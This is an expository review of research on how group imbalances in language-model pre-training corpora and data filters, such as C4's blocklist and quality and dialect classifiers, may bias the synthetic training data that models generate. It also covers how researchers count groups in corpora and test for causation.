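# How imbalances in pre-training data bias the training data that language models generate

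## How a corpus imbalance can reach generated training data

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from an enormous collection of documents, most of them copied from the web. These documents contain much more text by and about some groups of people than others. People now use language models to write training data for other models, or for later versions of the same model. If the generated examples repeat the imbalance in the original documents, a model trained on them may pick it up too. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and every step between the web page and the final model needs its own test.

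### Corpora, generators and augmentation data

Specialists call the original collection the pre-training corpus. Many developers keep theirs secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the one behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Web pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web, supply 76.1% of the tokens. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and Wikipedia 0.04%.

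A model fresh from pre-training only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers requests. The Olmo team fine-tuned its model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, then used reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more likely by rewarding them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pre-training figure. This difference is a weak reason to suspect the pre-training corpus when a model shows a bias, because post-training comes last and acts directly on how the assistant answers, so a small amount of it may be enough to change a tendency.

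The model that writes new training examples is the generator. Its examples are augmentation data when someone adds them to a human-written training set or puts them in place of part of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, set this out in symbols. Let D₀ be the original data and Dₐ the augmentation data, and let D be the two combined. The generated share is then

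γ = |Dₐ| / |D|,

so that γ = 0.2 means the generator wrote one example in five. (Their own name for γ is the "bias ratio", which takes for granted that the generated part is the biased part.) In their main arrangement the generator and the learner are the same model: it writes Dₐ, and the researchers then fine-tune it on D. They call the passing on or strengthening of bias along this route bias inheritance.

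Models also train on generated text before post-training. Many developers add a phase called midtraining between pre-training and post-training that uses more specialised material, such as mathematics and worked instructions. About 58% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix comes from sources that the team labels synthetic.

### Why people generate data

Researchers enlarged small datasets long before they had capable language models. They replaced words with synonyms, or translated a sentence into another language and back, as *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) recounts. Those methods required an existing sentence to alter, but a language model can generate as many examples as the budget allows from only a description of the category.

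The plainest reason to generate training data is that real examples are scarce. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a dataset for classifying defects that held 131 real examples, spread unevenly over the labels; the generated replacement had 500 for every label. Human-written and human-labelled text is also expensive, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) names this expense as the reason researchers tried generated data. Privacy is a third reason. A hospital that cannot share its records might share invented ones that, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), keep the statistical properties of the real records and identify nobody. Those properties include how many patients belong to each group, so a faithful copy keeps the imbalance.

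The most relevant motive here for generating training data is a shortage of examples from small groups. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Nallapuneni (2025) uses a language model to write counterfactual examples for underrepresented groups without changing each example's label. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyze the idea mathematically. They divide a dataset with two groups and two labels into four cells, and study the effect of adding synthetic examples until every cell is as large as the largest. Their equations separate the benefit of changing the proportions from the harm of using a generator whose examples differ from real ones.

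People use a language model to generate training data because they have little text about a group, but the model may itself have been trained on a corpus with little text about that group.

### One case, from web page to classifier

Online biographies illustrate this chain. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched sixteen Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name and then state an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the researchers could infer each subject's likely gender from the pronouns. The task was to predict a person's occupation from the biography with its first sentence removed. This is useful to recruiters, who often read candidates' websites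 by hand to work out what they do.

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on a corpus containing pages like the ones in that data, then asks it for 1,000 biographies of surgeons using Li and colleagues' neutral prompt, "Write a 100 words biography of a [profession]." The prompt names the profession, so each biography comes already labeled. It doesn't name a gender, so the model has to supply one. A model's default output is what it writes when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

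If the default output reproduced the share in those web biographies, 146 of the 1,000 surgeons would be women. If the generator exaggerated the pattern, there might be 50. If post-training had rewarded even-handed answers, there might be 500 or more. Suppose there are 146, and the developer mixes the generated biographies with 1,000 real ones, deliberately balanced at 500 women and 500 men. The generated share is 0.5, and women's share of the surgeons has dropped from half to 32.3% (646 of 2,000), although nobody decided to unbalance the data.

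The last step is to train the occupation classifier. Training fits one rule that keeps the total error across all examples small, and mistakes about a small group add little to that total. Ma and colleagues describe two ways this can hurt such a group. The first is through group size, because when there are few women's biographies overall, the boundary between "surgeon" and "not a surgeon" is fitted mainly to men's biographies. The second is through prevalence, because when a smaller share of women's biographies than of men's are labelled "surgeon", the classifier treats wording typical of women's biographies as evidence against the label. In either case, under conditions they specify, the classifier recognises a smaller fraction of real women surgeons than of real men surgeons, and the difference is called the equal opportunity gap. As a result, the recruiter's search for surgeons misses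 some women who are surgeons.

The imbalance can stop at any step in this chain. The generator may not reproduce it, the developer can rebalance the generated biographies, and a classifier may identify surgeons from details that work equally well for everyone, such as a residency, a hospital or an operation. Counting the women and men also misses differences in the content of their biographies. A thousand generated biographies of surgeons could include 500 of women and still give the women shorter careers and more children than the men.

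### The claim, and who counts as a minority

In appendix A.1 of their paper, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in its 2026 conference proceedings, Li and colleagues state the general claim. Pre-training data, they write, contain too much about majority groups and too little about minority groups, by gender, race, age and culture, and this unevenness biases what the model goes on to generate. Three separate consequences are packed into the passage:

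- The model favours responses that align with the majority group.
- It understands minority groups poorly, and so writes worse text about them.
- It repeats and reinforces stereotypes about them.

The passage cites no study for any of the three, so they are best read as hypotheses, and each needs a different measurement. To test for majority-aligned responses, one can leave the group out of the prompt and see who appears in the answer or whose opinions it expresses. To test for worse text, one has to name the group and compare quality, for instance factual errors, vagueness, or how similar the group's members are made to seem. To test for stereotypes, one can name the group and look at which traits and roles the model attaches to it. A generator could pass one of these tests and fail another, as in the example of the 500 women surgeons and their short careers. All three hypotheses also include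 a causal claim, and finding a stereotype in the output does not show that a shortage of text in the corpus caused it.

When Li and colleagues call women the minority group and men the majority, they mean shares of the data, not of the population. The two can differ greatly. English is the mother tongue of 5.2% of the world's people, but more than half of Wikipedia's editors give it as their primary language, according to *Biases in Large Language Models* (Navigli, Conia and Ross, 2023). A group's share can also vary within the data. Because a group can be scarce among surgeons and plentiful among nurses, De-Arteaga and colleagues determine which gender is underrepresented separately for each occupation.

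Whether the 14.6% share is too small depends on the benchmark. Equal shares, labour statistics, and the graduates now entering surgery each give a different shortfall. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole. They also acknowledge that relying on "he" and "she" erases anyone who fits neither. This way of counting makes that group's share of the dataset zero.

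### Two other suspects

Li and colleagues list two more sources of bias in augmentation data. One is human bias in data collection, because the people who create and choose the datasets introduce their own prejudices. The other is the limits of the models, which lack the mechanisms of human thought and often choose different answers than people do to the same question.

Human choices produce much of the imbalance in a corpus. Navigli and colleagues describe data selection bias, the systematic error that comes from choosing some texts and not others, and argue that it sets off a cascade of other biases. They point both to the people who write the text (87% of Wikipedia's editors are men) and to the people who decide which text to use. Building the Olmo 3 corpus involved many decisions about which text to use. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them by discarding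 spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and every document in which a language detector found no English. After deleting duplicates, it scored the remaining pages with a quality classifier, whose training examples of good text came partly from chatbot conversations and a forum where people ask for simple explanations. High-scoring pages could then appear in the corpus up to seven times. These are all reasonable engineering decisions, and any of them could change how much text the corpus holds about a given group. Navigli and colleagues think that even a model trained on the entire web would be biased, because of what people have put there.

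The limits of models are just as hard to separate from the data. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) considers three statistical facts about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means. Blue clothing is a harmless accident of the present day. The dress reflects who currently does the job, and most people would think it wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for distinguishing these facts, because training rewards it only for matching the probabilities of observed text, where all three appear as words that occur together.

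Resnik concludes that harmful bias is inevitable in models of this design. He argues this in principle, in what he labels a position paper, and grants that prompting can bring a model to answer with less bias or even none. His nurse example also applies to generated training data. When a generator makes every nurse a woman, the corpus supplied the association and the model treated it as required. Removing either factor might remove the fault, so there may be no good answer to which one is the real cause. Researchers can still test how the output changes when they alter the corpus and hold the model's design and training fixed.

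### Scarce text and slanted text

A corpus can be imbalanced because it contains too little text about a group, or because it contains plenty that portrays the group in a skewed way. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates why the difference matters with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more photographs of women. Her colleague has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He also collects many more women's records, but the program doesn't improve, because his data already included enough women. The problem was in the ratings, and the new records came with more of the same ratings.

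Suresh and Guttag call scarcity "representation bias," and a corpus can have it even when the sampling is correct. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly representative sample is 5% about that group, and a model will probably still be less reliable about it. Slanted text is closer to what they call "historical bias," where the problem is in the world itself and the data may describe it accurately. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Whether the results should match that figure is a question about values that better sampling can't settle.

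In the biography case, women surgeons are scarce in the corpus. Women nurses are probably not scarce, but their biographies may focus on kindness, with little about skill. Adding real biographies of women surgeons would help with the scarcity, but adding biographies of nurses from the same websites would repeat the emphasis on kindness. A generator that had learned this emphasis could reproduce it in thousands of biographies.

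The stereotype part of Li and colleagues' claim, as worded, is therefore the least secure of the three. They trace stereotypes to a shortage of text about minority groups, but a model could just as well learn a stereotype from an abundance of slanted text, and the repetition would strengthen it. The two faults can also be hard to tell apart. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that an unrepresentative sample can create accidental correlations that closely resemble the traces of historical prejudice. If a corpus held only twenty biographies of surgeons from some small country, and fifteen happened to mention charity work, a generator might make charity a fixed trait of surgeons from there, although none of the biographers believed it was one. Counting documents would reveal the shortage of biographies, but it would not detect the bias against the nurses, which lies in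 the wording of many pages.

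## Counting who appears in a pre-training corpus

Web pages rarely state which groups their authors belong to or which groups the text concerns, so anyone counting groups in a corpus has to rely on clues such as pronouns, names, authors' descriptions of themselves and dialect. Some of these clues show whom a text is about, and others suggest who wrote it. A corpus could hold thousands of London newspaper profiles of Nigerian surgeons and hardly any blogs by them. A generator trained on it would then have learned about Nigerian surgeons mainly from other people's descriptions.

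### Pronouns and group words

The simplest method is to search every document for a fixed list of words and report the percentage of documents that contain them. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests for language models, reports these percentages for several public datasets. Male pronouns generally appear in more documents than female ones, and on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links, the ratio is 3.78 to 1. The paper also cites a count from the training data of Google's PaLM model, where 30% of the items contained male pronouns and 14% contained female ones.

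Estimates of how often women and men appear in a corpus can depend on which words are counted. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the language model of that name, found "she" pronouns in fewer documents than "he" pronouns, but "female" in more documents than "male". Writers may mention gender more often when the person is a woman, as in "female surgeon", so the frequency of "female" is a poor guide to how much of the text concerns women. Other group words have several meanings. "White" and "black" are the most frequent group words in *ROBBIE*, probably because they often refer to colours. Counting "they" doesn't show how often non-binary people appear, because the word usually refers to several people.

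Pronoun counts also miss people who write about themselves. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had Olmo 3 models write 9,600 short narratives about workers, using prompts that stated each worker's gender. In 15.9% of the narratives, the worker spoke in the first person and no gendered pronoun appeared. The researchers therefore used a second language model to infer the worker's gender from each narrative, and it matched the gender in the prompt 90.5% of the time.

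They also counted gendered words in the example answers that the Olmo team used for fine-tuning, and found a 7.7% surplus of female words. But when they classified each mention of 15 occupations by gender, men outnumbered women in most of the occupations. A dataset can therefore contain more female words overall while women remain scarce in the occupations for which a developer wants biographies. Thaler and colleagues have counted gender by occupation in Dolma, the pre-training corpus of an earlier Olmo model.

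Word matching can also give a rough measure of slant, by counting positive and negative words near a group's name. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, a widely used corpus that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in articles from Al Jazeera, so the slant of a corpus depends partly on which websites it includes.

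### Named people, authors and dialects

Researchers can learn more about a person from a name than from a pronoun if they have a database in which to look it up. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and used software to find personal names. They matched the names to Wikipedia pages, then looked up each person's gender and origin in a table of 10.8 million people that they had built mainly from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. On average, a sample contained 128,025 mentions of people they could identify. Women account for 21.5% of these mentions, and people in a category the researchers call "post-colonial", which includes Western minorities such as African Americans, account for 16.1%.

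This method finds only people prominent enough for Wikipedia. A hospital's page about its nurses would probably add nothing to the count. The researchers also acknowledge that their database contains more men than women and more Westerners than other people, which affects whom the software can recognise.

The pronouns and names in a text don't identify its author. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied authors through the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites, pairing each with another page from the same site. They trained a model to extract the roles that people claim for themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". Using software that recognises place names, they assigned a country to 63.2% of the sites, compared with the 10.4% they could have covered using country codes in web addresses, such as .uk. They left out race and gender, which authors state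 less often and a program could easily get wrong. Three quarters of the sites belong to organisations, and the data excludes anyone without a website of their own.

Dialect is another clue to authorship. Blodgett and colleagues built a dialect classifier from US census figures on race and ethnicity and 60 million tweets with known locations. It estimates how likely a document is to belong to each of four categories: African American Language (a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use), Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English, and "other". Dodge and colleagues gave each C4 document its most likely label. The labels were white-aligned for 97.8% of documents, Hispanic-aligned for 0.09% and African American for 0.07%.

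These labels are unreliable for single documents. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) had three native speakers of African American Language check C4 documents that the classifier had assigned to it. They found recognisable features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%, so the classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

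### How a filter changes a group's share

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and a filter changes a group's share whenever it removes a larger fraction of one group's documents than of another's. Take 1,000 documents, 900 about a majority group and 100 about a minority. A filter that removes 10% of the majority documents and 30% of the minority documents leaves 810 and 70. The minority share falls from 10% to 70/880, or about 8.0%. In general, if s is the minority share before filtering, and r₁ and r₂ are the fractions removed from the majority and the minority, the new share is

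s′ = s(1 − r₂) / [s(1 − r₂) + (1 − s)(1 − r₁)].

The minority's share fell by only two percentage points here, although the filter removed nearly a third of the text about the minority. A second filter with the same removal rates would compound the effect, leaving 729 majority and 49 minority documents, a minority share of 6.3%.

The best-known real case is C4, whose makers deleted every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally drawn up to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this filter and found that it removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. They also sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic. The largely sexual clusters held 31% of the documents, and other clusters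 concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

Among 22 patterns for gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with deletion. The researchers read a sample of deleted documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Deleting such documents further reduced the amount of already scarce text for no benefit. But most of the sample was offensive or sexual, so the blocklist probably also removed a good deal of slanted text about gay people. Counting mentions does not distinguish between these two kinds of deletion.

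*AboutMe* extended the question to filters that select for quality or for English. Lucy and colleagues reproduced six quality filters and four language detectors from earlier models, and for most of them simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. One quality filter copied GPT-3's, which scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. It removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed about 20% of the pages by people who call themselves "mama" or "momma". These filters partly selected for topic, and different groups of people write about different topics. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score slightly lower.

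The language detectors disproportionately removed pages from Asia, and one was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages were in English but full of product names and local place names, and others mixed English with a second language. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Unexpectedly, individuals' pages survived more often than those of organisations, which can afford editors, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

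### Newer audits of filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikidata count was the first step in a benchmark of seven filters. Two are word lists, one of which, the Shutterstock list, is C4's blocklist, and three are classifiers of toxic language. The other two measure how closely a document resembles Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

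| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
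| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The figures only partly support Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering for harm worsens the underrepresentation of women. In each of the first five rows, one of the two groups of women loses the largest fraction, but the losses are too small to change the proportions much. The Shutterstock list, for example, lowers women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText filter has a much bigger effect and raises women's share to 24.7%. On these figures, using both kinds of filter would give women a larger share of mentions than they have in the raw web text.

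The losses are small partly because the researchers applied the word lists to single sentences. C4's makers deleted a whole document if it contained one listed word, so in practice the same list would have removed more text about every group. The losses also vary within a group. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered samples. Removing these mentions leaves less text about women, but the remaining text may associate them less with pornography.

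Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) audited four pre-training filters and three guardrails (models that check an assistant's inputs and outputs for harmful content during use) in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents and identified mentions of gender and regional origin. One of the filters, the Shutterstock list, flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, though this figure may rest on few sentences, because a region needed only 50 to be included. Meta's guardrail, Llama-Guard, flagged 30.1% of the sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men.

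The researchers calculated these percentages only within the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. Suppose that the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about women, 6 of them through the Shutterstock list, and 20 of 1,000 sentences about men, 9 of them through the list. The list's rate would then be 60% for women and 45% for men, even though it had removed fewer sentences about women. The 2025 benchmark is better evidence of how filtering changes a group's share, because it divides by all mentions. There, too, the list removes more text about women, but at rates of 3% or 4%.

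The guardrail results have the same restriction, but guardrails can also affect generated data directly. A developer who uses one to screen a generator's output may discard examples about groups whose text the pre-training filters had already reduced.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these figures probably exaggerate how often the systems make mistakes on ordinary web text.

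### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues made the most thorough count of one group's language. They ran the dialect classifier over 12 open corpora, sampling the four largest. Documents labelled as African American Language make up 0.007% of RedPajama, or seven in every 100,000. The highest share, 0.18%, is in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. The lowest, 0.0009%, is in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only educational pages. In C4 the share is 0.11% without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The true shares may be lower because the annotators found many false hits, but the classifier also misses passages of African American Language inside documents written mostly in mainstream English.

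Even among the C4 texts that have the right features, annotators thought that 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. In an earlier study, annotators made a similar judgment about only 21% of texts that people had really written. Of the doubtful C4 texts, 70% did not look like human writing, and the rest included posts by companies imitating the language in order to advertise. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out of C4 shared runs of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics may well be by native speakers, but they differ from everyday speech, and nothing in the corpus marks them as lyrics.

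The blocklist reduced the amount of text and also changed the mix of grammatical features in it. Before filtering, the most frequent feature was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running". This feature was far rarer in the documents that remained, so the blocklist may have affected writers from some regions or social classes more than others.

Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5% of the texts remaining in C4 reinforce stereotypes and that 28.9% are inappropriate for a model to generate. The first figure deserves little weight because the annotators' agreement about stereotypes was slightly worse than chance (κ = −0.021, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement about appropriateness was also low (κ = 0.188).

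The researchers then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. In the first experiment they took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier labelled as African American Language with a probability of at least 80%, and an equal number that it labelled as white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the texts labelled African American. But in C4, fewer than a third of the texts the classifier scored in this range were really African American Language. If RedPajama-v2 contains similar lists of search terms, some of what the filters removed was junk that they should remove. The texts labelled African American were also shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most filters favour long pages.

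The second experiment avoided the classifier's worst errors by using known sources: transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. Such filters would therefore let through the most natural examples of the language, but few transcripts of conversations are available online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

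### Languages and cultures

Token counts by language are the usual substitute for a count of cultures. A popular illustration compares English and Javanese in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, but the original table in *mT5* (2020), the paper that introduced the corpus, lists 2.733 trillion and 300 million. The 600,000 figure seems to be the number of Javanese pages, and it understates the number of Javanese tokens by a factor of 500. By the original table, English still has about 9,000 times as many tokens as Javanese.

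The mix of languages a model is trained on may differ from the mix in the corpus. In mT5's training data, each language's share was proportional to the amount of its text in the corpus raised to the power 0.3, which shrinks large differences. English supplied 5.67% of the training data and Javanese 0.43%, a ratio of 13 to 1. This method raises Javanese's share by repeating the same pages more often, without adding new text. A count of unique pages in the Olmo 3 corpus would also need to be adjusted for repetition, because its best-scoring pages are repeated.

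Language is also a crude guide to culture, since people in many countries write in English. Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's English pages came from by locating the servers that host them. The United States hosts 51.3% of the pages. India hosts 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures must be too low for some countries, because a Nigerian blog on an American server counts as American. Lucy and colleagues avoided this error by reading place names on "about" pages, but American and British sites still predominated.

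### Age and other missing counts

Li and colleagues include age in their claim about unbalanced pre-training data, but none of the filter audits described here counts people by age. The closest evidence comes from captioned images used to train models. According to Lucy and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that a common filter for such data excludes older women and younger men at higher rates. This result may not hold for text.

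Age is hard to count with the usual methods. "Old" and "young" describe houses and companies as well as people, no pronoun marks age, and few authors give theirs. Wikidata has birth dates for many well-known people, but working out their age when a page appeared also requires the page's date, which is often unknown. Dodge and colleagues had to use the date the Internet Archive first saved each page, and the archive had saved only about 65% of the pages.

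The methods create other gaps. Stranisci and colleagues leave social class, religion and political belief to future work because word lists capture them poorly. People who use pronouns such as "xe" can be counted, but Lucy and colleagues found only about 21 websites, out of 10.3 million, whose "about" pages mainly used such pronouns.

### When the corpus is secret

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus, summarizes what other developers had disclosed about theirs by then. Anthropic had disclosed "next to nothing" about Claude's corpus. Meta had given the size of Llama 2's, two trillion tokens, but no list of sources. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models did not mention filtering for harm.

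A developer can publish counts without publishing the text, as Meta did with its pronoun figures for Llama 2. Outsiders cannot check such figures, and Meta's results for "she" and "female" show how much the counts depend on which words are chosen. Still, developers could answer many of the questions in this section by publishing group counts before and after each filter.

Without such a table, researchers use open corpora as stand-ins. Deas and colleagues deliberately included some that imitate commercial ones. The share of African American Language is tiny in all of them, so it is probably tiny in a secret corpus built from similar web pages. But the share is about 25 times as high in RedPajama-v2 as in RedPajama, so no single open corpus can show what the share is in a secret one. If a company has described its filters, researchers can also run copies of them on a sample of Common Crawl,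 as the audits did, to see which groups lose the most text. This still misses any books or licensed text the company added, and the effect of running several filters in sequence.

Before choosing a generator, a developer can pick one with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3, and count how often the relevant groups appear in it. Anyone committed to a closed model can still count the groups in the data it generates. If only 50 of 1,000 surgeons in that data are women, the data need correcting whatever the corpus contains.

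## Testing whether the imbalance causes the model's bias

If a corpus mentions few women surgeons and a model trained on it writes about few women surgeons, the cause could be the corpus, the wording of the prompt, the later stages of training or the way people sample the model's text. To show that the corpus is the cause, researchers need a plausible mechanism and evidence that the output changes when the corpus does.

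### How frequencies become predictions

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then receives a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the words "The surgeon washed" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "his" 700 times and by "her" 300 times. If the model gives "her" the probability q and "his" the rest, its average penalty is

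−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.3. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in the corpus, whether they come from the hospitals, the websites or a filter.

Sampling can exaggerate this imbalance. Developers often generate text at a "temperature" T below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, the 30% for "her" becomes 23%. If the model always picks the most probable word, "her" never appears.

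Most prompts don't occur in the corpus, so the model has to predict from similar contexts. If the corpus has a million pages about weddings in a large country, failing to learn the local customs adds a lot to the training loss, and training corrects it. If the corpus has only fifty pages about weddings in a small country, failing to learn the customs adds almost nothing to the loss, and the model can rely on what it has learned about weddings in general. If this explanation is right, the model should mention a small group too rarely when the prompt doesn't specify a group, and should produce generic text about the group when the prompt names it.

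A model's default output depends on its training objective and size as well as its corpus. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoders and decoders of various sizes, all trained on the same data. Decoders, the type that most assistants use, learned to predict the next token, while encoders learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. When the researchers had them supply the missing pronoun in sentences about workers, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Larger decoders also used fewer male pronouns than smaller ones.

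### Evidence from rare facts

The effect of scarcity is easiest to measure with facts, because an answer is either right or wrong. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took thousands of trivia questions and counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each one. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around ten thousand.

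The researchers tested whether questions about rare facts are harder, using a second set of questions that human annotators had answered with the relevant text in front of them. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, although finding an answer in a text is a different task from remembering it.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained one model on C4 and another on a copy of C4 from which they had deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the original C4, and both did badly on questions that had only a few. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted,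 so their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

The effect of frequency also depends on the model's size and how far it has been trained. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models of different sizes that were trained on public data in the same order, with saved copies from throughout training. Accuracy on factual questions and arithmetic began to track the frequency of the relevant terms only about 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller models mostly failed at these tasks however common the terms were. An experiment on a small model could therefore miss an effect that appears in a large one.

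In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review later research on rare knowledge and warn that common evaluation practices hide models' failures on it. For example, if 20 of a test's 1,000 questions concern a small group and the model gets all 20 wrong, its score falls by only two percentage points.

### Cultures with few pages

Forgetting a poet's birthplace is a different failure from writing generic text about a group. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to the second in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, complete sentences such as "My neighbor is [culture]. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures. For each culture, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, and used another model to pick out the dishes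 and garments. Then they searched Dolma, OLMo 7B's training corpus, for documents that could have taught the model to associate each item with the culture.

A document counts as evidence for a pairing only if it is sufficiently focused on the culture. The researchers score this as

log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures).

A page that mentions Malaysia six times and other countries three times scores log₂ 2 = 1. Pages that score 0 or more qualify if the dish and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that the model could take in at once. Pages that score between −1 and 0 qualify only if the dish and the culture are within two sentences of each other. For every dish, the researchers then calculate the fraction of its pages that supports each culture. They call a pairing memorised if that culture's fraction is at least 2.6 standard deviations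 above the average for all the cultures that the model paired with the dish.

By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items. For many of the others, the model seems to have fallen back on general patterns. Some, such as T-shirts, came up for at least half of the cultures. Others belonged to a different culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour, or were vaguer terms, such as "robe", for a specific garment. Cultures that appear more often in Dolma had more memorised items, and some that rarely appear had none. The model was also more likely to use items from the frequently mentioned cultures when it wrote about other cultures.

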